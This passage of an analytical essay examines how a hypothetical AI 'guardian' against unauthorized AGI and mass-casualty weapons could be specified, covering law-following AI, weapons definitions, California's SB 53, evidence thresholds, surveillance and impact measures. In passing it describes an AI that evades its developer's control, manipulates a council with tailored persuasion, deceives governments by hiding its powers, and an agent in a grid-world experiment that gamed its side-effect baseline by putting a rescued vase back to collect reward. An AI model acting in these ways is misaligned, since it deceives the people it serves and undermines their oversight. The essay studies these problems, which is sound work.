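O'Keefe and colleagues make a related argument about AI agents in general. They want AI agents to refuse illegal orders in high-stakes settings such as government. They argue that law is a more legitimate source of limits than values an AI company chooses, though they concede that law's moral legitimacy is imperfect. They mention the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, whose image generator portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. People broadly agree that law is found in sources such as constitutions, statutes and court decisions, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning, whereas ethics has no comparable agreed sources or courts.

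The agent must also have the right attitude to the law. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast two attitudes. The "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law. People who take what Hart called the "internal point of view" treat the law as a standard for their own conduct. Since nobody could punish a guardian, only the second attitude would restrain it. A designer could aim for behavior that fits this attitude without settling whether a machine can have it.

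In *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier LessWrong post, O'Keefe explains that a law-following AI would follow a defined set of human rules, not necessarily every law. A commenter asks whether it would be better to encode what people want. For authorizing an AGI, an institution such as voting has a clear advantage, because some people want an AGI soon and others never want one. A vote can produce an answer without requiring them to agree first on what is good.

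For cases where the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the AI predict how a court would decide, which ties its interpretation to a human authority. But the AI must leave out of its prediction any chance that it could bribe or intimidate the judges, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to pardon it. American federal courts face a similar problem when they have to predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law. They would clearly be wrong to take into account that the deciding judge accepts bribes. A guardian that predicts an institution's decisions therefore has to separate the institution's reasons from improper influences on it. O'Keefe and colleagues add that many legal questions within government are unlikely ever to reach a court, so there may be no decision to predict.

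They also worry that a single judge could change how every law-following AI interprets the law, so they suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country, which would reduce the influence of one judge's peculiar views. A guardian's designers could copy the idea, but they would have to choose which countries and courts to draw the panel from.

AI could also make institutions much more durable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal far more easily than human ones, and that a world government's constitution could therefore last for an extremely long time. It recommends *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which argues that AGI could preserve a detailed set of values and run institutions that pursue them for millions of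 years or more.

Such an institution could also store minds that understood the text, such as emulations of the people who wrote it, and consult them about ambiguous cases. This would help with open texture, because the emulations could respond to inventions the original writers had never imagined. But their answers would still depend on how someone described the case. The designers would also have to choose whom to copy, and whether to follow the copies' first answer or the one they reached after years of discussion.

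### What the guardian would still have to judge

Suppose the designers use the best of these ideas and write a rule that allows an AGI only if a named council approves it by a two-thirds vote, under its published charter, without bribery, threats or deception. The guardian could usually apply this rule by checking facts. It wouldn't need to know whether the AGI would make people happier or the world more just.

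If the council used the charter's amendment procedure to let its chair decide alone, the guardian would have to decide whether it was still the same council. People usually excuse a form that arrives a day late, but a guardian might treat the lateness as canceling the permission. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, warn that automatic enforcement can apply rarely enforced rules where legislators never intended. They also ask whether a law-following AI should follow a law's text or its purpose, and conclude that designers have to make "explicit design decisions about legal interpretation and values."

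Deception is harder to define. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the American rule that a party can get out of a contract if it agreed because of the other party's fraudulent or material misrepresentation and was justified in relying on it. This rule would cover a laboratory that fabricated its safety tests. But every application leaves something out, and the guardian can't decide whether an omission was material without knowing what the council members cared about.

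The familiar legal categories may also miss new kinds of pressure. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them with superhuman intellect, speed or scale. For example, a citizen who writes a persuasive letter to a council member is taking part in politics, but an AI that studies each member for a year and sends each one the letter most likely to persuade them might not be, even if every sentence is true.

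The guardian has the same problem with its own influence. If it foresees a danger and doesn't mention it, the council votes without knowing the most important fact, but if it does, its choice of words may decide the vote. The designers could require it to publish a forecast under the same headings for every project. That would limit how much it could manipulate the council, although somebody would have to choose the headings.

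In a constitutional crisis, it may be impossible to say who the council is. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, that military AIs could either follow their best interpretation of the law or stay out of the crisis. A guardian that did nothing would let disputed projects proceed, so to stay out it would have to treat every project as unauthorized until the dispute ended. This is a sensible default because people can reverse a refusal later, but perhaps not the creation of an AGI. However, anyone who could prolong the dispute could then block AGI indefinitely.

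The council might also follow every procedure, without being deceived, and still authorize an AGI that the guardian expects to kill everyone. If permission depends only on the council's decision, the guardian has to let the project go ahead. If the designers add an exception for catastrophes, the guardian gets the final say, and the designers have to specify how bad and how likely a catastrophe must be. They could leave themselves fewer judgments by limiting the exception to AGIs with at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, but then the guardian would accept an AGI that kept everyone alive under a permanent tyranny.

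Authorization therefore removes much of the complexity. Instead of defining a good future, the designers have to define a legitimate decision, including which kinds of influence make it illegitimate and whether any decision is too terrible to accept. This is probably the easier task, because people disagree less about bribery than about the ideal society. It becomes difficult when an AI influences people in ways for which they have no settled rules.

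### Who would authorize the guardian?

No existing body could authorize an AGI worldwide. National regulators have power only within their own jurisdictions, and Scher and colleagues' agreement is only a proposal. The United Nations Security Council can impose duties on every member state, but it has no procedure for licensing an AGI, and any of its five permanent members could veto an authorization. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence, so people would probably have to create such a body deliberately.

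People would have to choose the authority before anyone switched on the guardian, or else leave that choice to its builders. Goertzel accepts that a nanny would need something like a world government. He can imagine the most powerful governments cooperating more closely, or one party installing the nanny without asking others' permission. In the second case, the guardian would itself begin as an unauthorized AGI.

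## What would count as a mass-casualty weapon?

Governments have been trying to define weapons of mass destruction since the 1940s, whereas courts have almost no experience with the word "AGI". The designers of a guardian that had to stop mass-casualty weapons could therefore start from existing law. But existing law contains several definitions that classify the same objects differently, partly because their drafters had different purposes.

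### Definitions by effect

Fandom's wiki article *Weapons of mass destruction* traces the phrase to a communiqué of November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada referred to "weapons adaptable to mass destruction." The first resolution of the UN General Assembly used the same words two months later. This wording is broad enough to include an airliner, since a terrorist can adapt one to mass destruction.

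The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments needed something more exact, because it had to know which weapons were unconventional and therefore another body's responsibility. TIME's *ARMAMENTS* reported that Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed counting anything that could do as much damage as "a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake." This definition depends only on effect, so it would cover any kind of invention. But floods can do anything from ruining a few basements to killing a hundred thousand people, so the comparison hardly shows how large the effect has to be.

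In 1948 the commission chose an open-ended list, which appears in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990). The list covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to any of these. The drafters evidently foresaw the problem of open texture and relied on destructive effect to solve it.

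But the weapons on the list differ enormously in how many people they have killed. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 100,000, while a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than 20. A guardian that extended the list to similar weapons would need to know which item to compare them with, because a new weapon that killed 500 people would qualify if compared with the nerve gas but not with the atomic bomb. Ordinary incendiary bombs aren't on the list, yet American bombers used them to kill about as many people in Tokyo on one night in March 1945 as the atomic bomb killed in Hiroshima.

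### Definitions by purpose

Defining a mass-casualty weapon by its effect works badly for chemicals and germs, because many of the dangerous ones are also useful. Chlorine can kill a crowd, but waterworks use it to make water safe to drink. Under the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, whether such "dual-use" substances are prohibited depends on what people intend to do with them.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar test, called the general purpose criterion. It counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention," and the types and quantities must be consistent with those purposes. To classify a drum of chlorine, an inspector has to find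 out what the owner intends to do with it, check whether the convention allows that use, and judge whether the use requires that much chlorine.

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post about an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, explains the advantage of the purpose test. The negotiators wanted to cover chemicals that nobody had made yet, which a list can't do. Under the purpose test, chlorine, an everyday industrial product, is a chemical weapon whenever someone deliberately releases it to harm people. At least for chemicals, this test handles open texture better than the 1948 clause, because nobody has to decide how much destruction is comparable.

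The value judgments in the Chemical Weapons Convention are in its list of permitted purposes. The list includes industry, agriculture, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't rely on toxicity, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Police may therefore use tear gas on protesters, but another article forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. The gas affects people's eyes the same way in both cases, but governments accepted only the police's reasons for using it. Someone who knew all the chemistry could still disagree with that decision.

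The purpose test also doesn't require mass casualties. The convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, permanent harm or temporary incapacitation to humans or animals. This definition is broad enough that federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a woman in Pennsylvania, under the statute that implements the convention in American law. Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the car door and mailbox of a woman who had had an affair with Bond's husband, and the victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb.

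In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Bond, but for different reasons. Six held that Congress hadn't meant the statute to cover such an ordinary crime. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that a literal reading would cover a parent who considers poisoning the family's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar. The other three thought that the words plainly covered Bond, and that Congress had exceeded its powers. A guardian with the same definition would have to choose between these readings, and it could not strike down the statute as the three justices would have done.

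### A definition by device

American criminal law has another definition, in a statute on the use of weapons of mass destruction. The definition, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, begins with "any destructive device", which another section of the code defines to include ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. It also covers weapons that use toxic chemicals, biological agents or dangerous levels of radiation. According to the official text on GovInfo, the offense applies to a person who acts "without lawful authority."

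The US federal definition of a weapon of mass destruction refers to intention in the part about chemicals, but it mostly depends on the kind of device. It doesn't require that the device be able to kill many people. In April 2013, two home-made bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260, and prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction.

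The American military uses the term more narrowly. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) quotes a military definition that covers only nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and only if they can cause mass casualties or "a high order of destruction." The Boston bombs don't meet this definition. Each definition suits its purpose. Prosecutors benefit from a broad offense that a jury can apply without estimating how many people a bomb might have killed, while a general planning to find an enemy's nuclear weapons needs a definition that excludes hand grenades.

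W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University found dozens of competing definitions. Some cover only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, others add conventional explosives, and the broadest include cyberattacks. Carus recommended returning to the UN's 1948 definition. If governments agreed, they would all use the same language, but the definition might still draw the line in the wrong place for a guardian.

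The table applies three of these definitions to the same cases.

| Case | UN definition of 1948 | Chemical Weapons Convention | US criminal statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home-made bomb kills three people | No | No | Yes |
| A waterworks stores chlorine for its own use | No | No | No |
| A terrorist releases chlorine to kill a crowd | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An army uses tear gas on enemy soldiers | No, since it isn't normally lethal | Yes | No |
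| A future weapon flattens cities without explosives, toxins or radiation | Yes | No | Probably not |

### Casualty thresholds in AI laws

Legislators writing AI laws have gone back to defining the danger by its effect, this time specifying a number of casualties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 53 as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models). California's governor signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that referred to "mass casualties" without specifying how many.

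The text of the new law appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as:

- giving expert-level help to someone making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
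- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Even specialists can get this structure wrong when they summarize it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and the kinds of conduct as alternatives. On that reading, a model could qualify by evading control without hurting anyone, but the law requires both the harm and the conduct.

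The number changed while the bill was going through the legislature. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee gives it as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. Lawmakers may have had good practical reasons for the change, but no discovery about AI could have shown them that 50 was correct.

New York's legislature also set the threshold at 100 people in its RAISE Act, but it was stricter about causation. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

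California can accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold of 50 people because the definition mostly determines what developers have to assess, publish and report. If the threshold is wrong, a company writes an unnecessary report or omits a useful one. SB 53 also requires a state department to review every year whether the definition of a frontier model, currently one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, still fits the technology. The required review doesn't cover the 50-person threshold. This seems reasonable, since a compute threshold goes out of date as technology improves, while the number of deaths that people consider catastrophic doesn't depend on technology in the same way.

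### What a number leaves open

After a disaster, officials can count the dead to see whether there are more than 50, but they need to know which harms to count. SB 53 treats deaths and serious injuries alike, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people crosses its threshold, while one that kills 50 doesn't unless it also destroys enough property to meet the alternative threshold of $1 billion. To set both thresholds, legislators also had to compare harm to people with property damage.

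The threshold also needs a time period. A poisoner who killed one person a week would kill more than 50 people in a year, but never that many in a single incident. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. None of the legal definitions treats a machete as a weapon of mass destruction. People who wanted the guardian to prevent mass killing would expect it to intervene in such a case, but people who wanted it to stop only unusually powerful weapons would not.

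A guardian has to act before anyone dies, so it also needs a probability. The table applies three readings of a 50-death threshold to four hypothetical weapons.

| Weapon | More likely than not to kill over 50 | Expected deaths over 50 | At least a 1% chance of killing over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to kill 40 | No | No (40) | No |
| 60% chance of killing 60 | Yes | No (36) | Yes |
| 10% chance of killing 1,000 | No | Yes (100) | Yes |
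| 0.1% chance of killing 100,000 | No | Yes (100) | No |

All three readings permit the weapon that is certain to kill 40, which is the only case they agree on. Someone who wants to prevent rare, enormous disasters has a reason to use expected deaths, but someone reluctant to interfere with people over small risks of harm will prefer one of the other readings. California's term "material" risk leaves the choice of reading to whoever applies the law.

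"Foreseeable" is even less definite for a guardian. A court normally asks what a reasonable person would have expected, and a reasonable person can't see very far ahead. A superintelligence might predict that a particular chemistry teacher will inspire a pupil who becomes a terrorist 20 years later. If the word means foreseeable to the guardian, a more intelligent guardian will have to count more ordinary activities as risks.

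A related problem is deciding which contributions count, since steelmakers, textbook authors and truck drivers all contribute to some bombings. California's test is whether a contribution was material, and New York's original test was whether harm was a probable consequence. Lawyers use these tests to assign blame, and they don't always suit prevention. SB 53, for instance, excludes information that people could already find in much the same form without using an AI model. This is fair to a developer whose model repeats widely available information. But dangerous information is just as deadly when it is easy to find, so a guardian that copied the exclusion would ignore some of the easiest ways to cause a massacre.

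### Research that can protect or harm

Protecting people from a disease often requires studying what makes it dangerous, and the results may help someone spread it. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an encyclopedia article on the treaty, says that a test based on intention blurs the line between defensive and offensive research. In the late 1990s, for example, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it would behave. American officials disagreed about whether the convention allowed building a bomb for a defensive purpose.

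A guardian would probably know people's intentions better than any treaty inspector does, though how it found them out would be a difficult question. Knowing intentions would help it detect lies, but would help less when a laboratory's staff want a vaccine and the ministry that pays them is also interested in a weapon, because the guardian would have to decide whose intention counts. It might also have to decide what to do about people whose intentions are good now but could change after a coup.

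Good intentions also don't make research safe. In 2011, two teams produced forms of bird flu that could spread between ferrets, to learn whether a natural virus might cause a human pandemic. Nobody seriously suspected them of making a weapon. An American advisory board first recommended leaving details out of their papers. In March 2012 it approved revised versions, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6.

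Some of that disagreement was probably about facts, such as how much the results would help people monitor wild viruses, and a superintelligence might settle those. But suppose all 18 members had agreed that publishing would prevent 10,000 deaths on average, and that it carried a one-in-a-million chance of helping someone kill a billion people, or 1,000 deaths on average. A member who compared the averages would publish. Another could refuse because no ordinary benefit seemed worth any added chance of such a catastrophe, or because scientists would be imposing the risk on people who hadn't agreed to it. The purpose test can't resolve this disagreement, because both members accept that the research is protective.

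### Nuclear arsenals

National laws mostly exempt their own governments' weapons. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the criminal statute applies only to people without lawful authority, so neither affects American nuclear missiles. A guardian for the whole world can't simply copy these exemptions. Every nuclear-armed state considers its own arsenal lawful, so an exemption for lawful weapons would cover all those arsenals, including any that a new government decided to build.

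The designers could follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. A guardian could easily check that date, but enforcing the rule would permanently protect five countries' monopoly on the most destructive weapons and disarm India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Many governments without nuclear weapons already think this arrangement is unfair, and some have joined a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

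Alternatively, the guardian could disarm everyone. Supporters of nuclear deterrence would object that the threat of retaliation has kept the great powers from fighting each other since 1945, and that removing that threat could lead to an enormous conventional war. Opponents think the luck of the last eighty years will run out, or that threatening to kill millions of civilians is wrong even if it works.

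The guardian would still be taking sides if it let states keep their weapons and only prevented their use. A missile that can never reach its target doesn't deter anybody who knows this, so if everyone knew about the guardian, it would abolish deterrence without removing any warheads. It could conceal its powers so that the threats remained believable, but then it would be deceiving every government on Earth for as long as the policy lasted.

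Part of this dispute is factual, since nobody knows how much peace deterrence has produced. Suppose the guardian worked it out and, to use invented figures, found that exempting the arsenals leaves a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 400 million people. Blocking them raises the annual chance of a conventional war that kills 20 million by one percentage point. Either policy then leads to 200,000 expected deaths a year. People who accepted these figures could still disagree, because some would rather avoid the largest disaster and others the more likely one.

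Courts haven't settled the matter either. In 1996, the International Court of Justice considered whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central point, and with its president's casting vote, the court said it couldn't reach a definite conclusion about a state acting in self-defense when its survival was at stake.

### Is a core of clear cases enough?

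A designer could reply that a guardian doesn't need to classify tear gas or ferret experiments. Hart observed that every legal concept has a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones, and the core here contains the disasters people most want to prevent. The guardian could act only in the clear cases and leave the rest to human governments.

The history of chemical weapons supports this reply. By July 2023, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. The convention's definition of a chemical weapon depends on intention and has debatable exceptions, but this didn't prevent the destruction because a warehouse full of nerve gas shells is easy to recognize. The designers could reduce the number of doubtful cases further by choosing a very high threshold, such as weapons that would probably kill a million people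 within a month. Governments would remain responsible for smaller weapons, such as the bombs in Boston.

But the convention's members mostly disposed of weapons they had built themselves and admitted to having. They also meet regularly and can change the rules. After a 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, they added chemicals of that type to the convention's lists. A guardian would have to decide about new weapons without such meetings, and people want a guardian largely because of new weapons. Goertzel, for instance, argues for a nanny because he expects advancing technology to let small groups do more and more damage.

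Governments have already considered banning weapons that don't exist yet. In 1975, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against all new types of weapons of mass destruction. Western governments thought such a ban would be too vague to verify and preferred to negotiate about particular weapons once somebody could identify them. No general treaty resulted. Negotiating about one weapon at a time worked fairly well when a new weapon took years to develop and every government could see what it did before agreeing to ban it.

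Suppose someone builds a million small drones, each able to kill one person. No single drone is a mass-casualty weapon, but the fleet might be, and so might the program that controls it. The same program could deliver medicine. A guardian that acts only against the kinds of weapon people recognized in 1948 would do nothing. If it instead acted against any weapon that would probably kill a million people within a month, it would have to estimate what the owner is likely to do and decide whether it may destroy the delivery service to remove the threat.

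A high threshold would leave many such cases to governments, but it would also allow attacks that kill several hundred thousand people. It still wouldn't leave nuclear arsenals to governments, because they clearly count as mass-casualty weapons under any definition based on effects.

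## On what evidence, and by what means, may the guardian act?

The prohibition uses the word "prevent" to cover both how sure the guardian must be before it acts and what it may do to people when it does. Designers would still have to specify both after settling what counts as an AGI, a permission and a weapon.

### Refraining and preventing

A person can fully obey "do not build AGI" by doing nothing, and eight billion people can do so at once without knowing what the others are doing. But a guardian told to "let no one build AGI" can never finish obeying, because, as with the inaction clause in Asimov's First Law, it can always do a little more to lower the chance of a violation.

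In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar contrast for rights. A side constraint limits what people may do in pursuit of any goal. Under what Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", the goal is to minimize the total amount of rights violation. He imagined a mob, enraged by a crime, killing and burning its way through part of a town. Somebody could calm it by punishing a man he knows is innocent. A utilitarian about rights would have to punish the man if that prevented worse violations, but a side constraint against violating rights forbids it.

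A guardian could face the same choice if it expects that building one unauthorized AGI would help it stop three others. If its goal is to minimize the number of unauthorized AGIs, it will build one. If "no unauthorized AGI" is only a side constraint on its own conduct, it will build none, but it will also have no reason to stop anyone else. So its designers have to give it the goal of preventing unauthorized AGI and add constraints to protect people from its methods.

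Researchers have proposed such constraints for AI in general. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes one by Bajgar and Horenovsky, in which capable systems learn to recognize whether a planned action risks violating negative human rights, and refrain if it does. Negative rights are rights against interference, such as the right not to be killed or imprisoned. No other goal may overrule this check. An AI can always pass the check by doing nothing, so this constraint is much less dangerous than a duty to protect everybody's rights. But stopping people from building an AGI normally means interfering with them, so a guardian would need to know which kinds of interference are violations. For example, whether seizing a dangerous computer violates its owner's rights depends on one's view of property.

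Nozick mostly avoided the question of whether side constraints may be violated to prevent a catastrophe. A guardian's designers have to answer it, because the reason for building a guardian is to prevent catastrophes.

### How much evidence is enough?

In a hypothetical world with 1,000,000 computing projects, 10 are secret attempts to build an AGI. The guardian's monitor misses 1 percent of these violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent projects. It therefore flags about 10 violations and 1,000 innocent projects. Although the monitor classifies nearly every project correctly, under 1 percent of the projects it flags are violations, because there are so many more innocent projects than violations.

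Whether the guardian should act on a flag depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let H be the harm of stopping an innocent project, L the loss averted by stopping a guilty one, and p the probability that a particular project is guilty. Stopping the project does an expected harm of (1 − p) × H, while leaving it alone means an expected loss of p × L. Stopping it is better on average if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

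p > H / (H + L).

| L compared with H | The guardian acts if p exceeds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | Stops nobody |
| 100 times | 0.99% | Stops nobody, though only just |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Stops all 1,010 flagged projects |
| 1 billion times | One in a billion | Stops all 1,000,000 projects |

Every row uses the same evidence. The verdict on the flagged projects changes when a missed violation is about 101 times as bad as a wrongful stop. The prohibition doesn't include a ratio, and the guardian couldn't discover the right one by watching people more closely.

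The last row is plausible. If an unauthorized AGI would kill all 8 billion people, and a wrongful stop harms its victim less than death would, then L is more than 8 billion times H. Even if only one unauthorized AGI in a hundred were that deadly, the ratio would be above 80 million. An unflagged project in this example still has about a one-in-ten-million chance of being guilty, so at that ratio the guardian would stop it too.

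The formula exaggerates the case for stopping everything because it treats each wrongful stop separately. If the guardian closes one weather service, people can use another, but if it closes them all, nobody gets a forecast. A better calculation would count that loss and weigh it against a small chance of extinction, which requires a value judgment.

Criminal courts use a very different ratio. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read this as making H ten times as large as L, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. But courts punish people for what they have already done, and societies accept weaker evidence when they want to prevent harm. A health officer may quarantine a ship's passengers even though most of them are probably healthy. Someone has to decide whether closing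 a laboratory is more like a conviction or a quarantine.

Before deciding, the guardian could inspect all 1,010 flagged projects with a second, independent test. Suppose this test misses 1 percent of the guilty and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent. About 10 guilty projects and 10 innocent ones would remain, so p would rise to almost 50 percent, and the guardian would act even if L were only 10 times H. But the inspection would involve searching the files of 1,000 innocent groups, and people disagree about how much harm a search does.

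A superintelligence would probably make far fewer mistakes than this monitor. If it were nearly certain about every project, almost any ratio would give the same verdicts. Such certainty is easiest to reach about machines that already exist. If a graduate student has a promising idea but hasn't decided what to do with it, there is no decision for a camera to record, so the guardian has to rely on a forecast. The earlier it acts, the less reliable the forecast will be, but if it waits for better evidence, it may need more force.

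The threshold also depends on the method, since a gentler method has a smaller H. Suppose, in invented units, that a warning phone call does 1 unit of harm to an innocent person and seizing her equipment does 1,000, while a violation does 10,000 units of harm in total. The threshold is then about 0.01 percent for a call and 9 percent for a seizure, so the guardian would call all 1,010 flagged projects and seize nothing. This assumes that a call stops a guilty project as reliably as a seizure does, which is doubtful because a call gives the project's staff time to hide.

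### Surveillance and preventive policing

The guardian can't flag a project without watching people. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for watching nearly everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

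Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in ten million were like that, there would be about 800 of them worldwide, and police who caught 99 percent would miss eight.

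Bostrom's most extreme remedy is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Computers interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a team. Bostrom thinks falling prices are making such a system feasible. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that the system could be abused.

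It is also uncertain whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom replies that a run of good luck is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially since people can't put an invention back after drawing it. That is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't establish how likely the danger is, and the case for putting a camera on everyone depends heavily on that probability.

More seriously, the surveillance could itself cause a catastrophe. A government with a camera on every citizen could find every opponent, so a tyranny might never fall. Replacing human officials with a guardian removes their temptation to abuse the system, but it also removes the officials who might refuse an order. And if the guardian has only one prohibition, it will watch a kidnapping through these cameras and do nothing.

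People also disagree about whether surveillance does harm if nobody misuses it. A guardian could read everyone's diary, find no plans for an AGI, and forget every word. Some would say it had harmed nobody, while others would feel it had taken something important from them.

### Interfering "as little as necessary"

Tegmark's Gatekeeper must prevent anyone from building another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Without the limit on interference, very different worlds would satisfy its prohibition. Conn's list of Tegmark's scenarios includes three in which nobody builds a superintelligence: a human-run surveillance state that bans certain AI research, a return to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish, and human extinction. A guardian that cared only about its prohibition would have no reason to prefer free people with helpful robots to an empty planet.

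To interfere as little as necessary, a guardian needs a scale for comparing how much it interferes by telling a lie, locking a door or burning down a laboratory. AI researchers have tried to create such scales, called impact measures, which are formulas that penalize an AI for changing the world more than its job requires. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe avoiding these extra changes as the "do nothing else" part of giving an AI a task, and they say a formal definition of it is elusive.

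### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start with goals such as "cure this person's cancer", which a powerful AI could achieve by killing the patient. They subtract a penalty for impact instead of listing everything the AI mustn't do. The AI then maximizes u − μR, where u is its success at the task, R is its impact, and μ sets how much the impact counts. They cap u but not R, so the AI can't make up for an enormous impact by doing its job extremely well.

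To calculate R, the AI compares the world with one in which nobody ever switched it on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing both worlds with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. The variables needn't matter to anybody. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

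Armstrong and Levinstein admit that every action changes the whole future slightly, and that people really want "no important impact". In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a close election differently because he ate apricots instead of biscuits. They don't want to count this as a high impact, since any trifle could have done the same, so they count only effects that the AI could predict. But a superintelligent guardian might predict how the apricots would affect the vote. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent with very detailed predictions has a stronger incentive not to act at all, because it sees large consequences everywhere.

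Comparing the outcome with a world where nobody switched the guardian on also has a more basic problem. In that world, someone may build an AGI that transforms civilization or ends it. A guardian that prevents this has made an enormous difference, so its penalty is largest when it succeeds.

Because a strict penalty on impact can block useful work, Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to allow particular large effects. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI calculates the laser's x-coordinate and another the y-coordinate, and each counts only the effects its answer would have if the other AI were switched off. The laser would then miss, so each AI can give the correct coordinate without expecting any impact, and the two coordinates together let the laser hit the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can observe their surroundings and notice each other,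 and a guardian has to observe its surroundings, so it would notice any partner it had.

### Keeping options open

Other impact measures count lost options instead of changes. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) have the AI estimate how easily it could still bring about each possible state of the world. The penalty is the average amount by which these estimates fall below those for a baseline. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable, so the penalty is larger.

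Researchers tested several baselines for measuring an agent's side effects in small grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person, and the agent's only task is to reach a goal square. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eating it could not be undone. In another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase before it falls off the end of a belt and breaks. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

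Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both mistakes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had introduced this "stepwise inaction" baseline together with a more general measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP gives the AI some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task. The AI never pursues them, but it loses reward for any action that changes how well it could. In the version from a later paper, the AI's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

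R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

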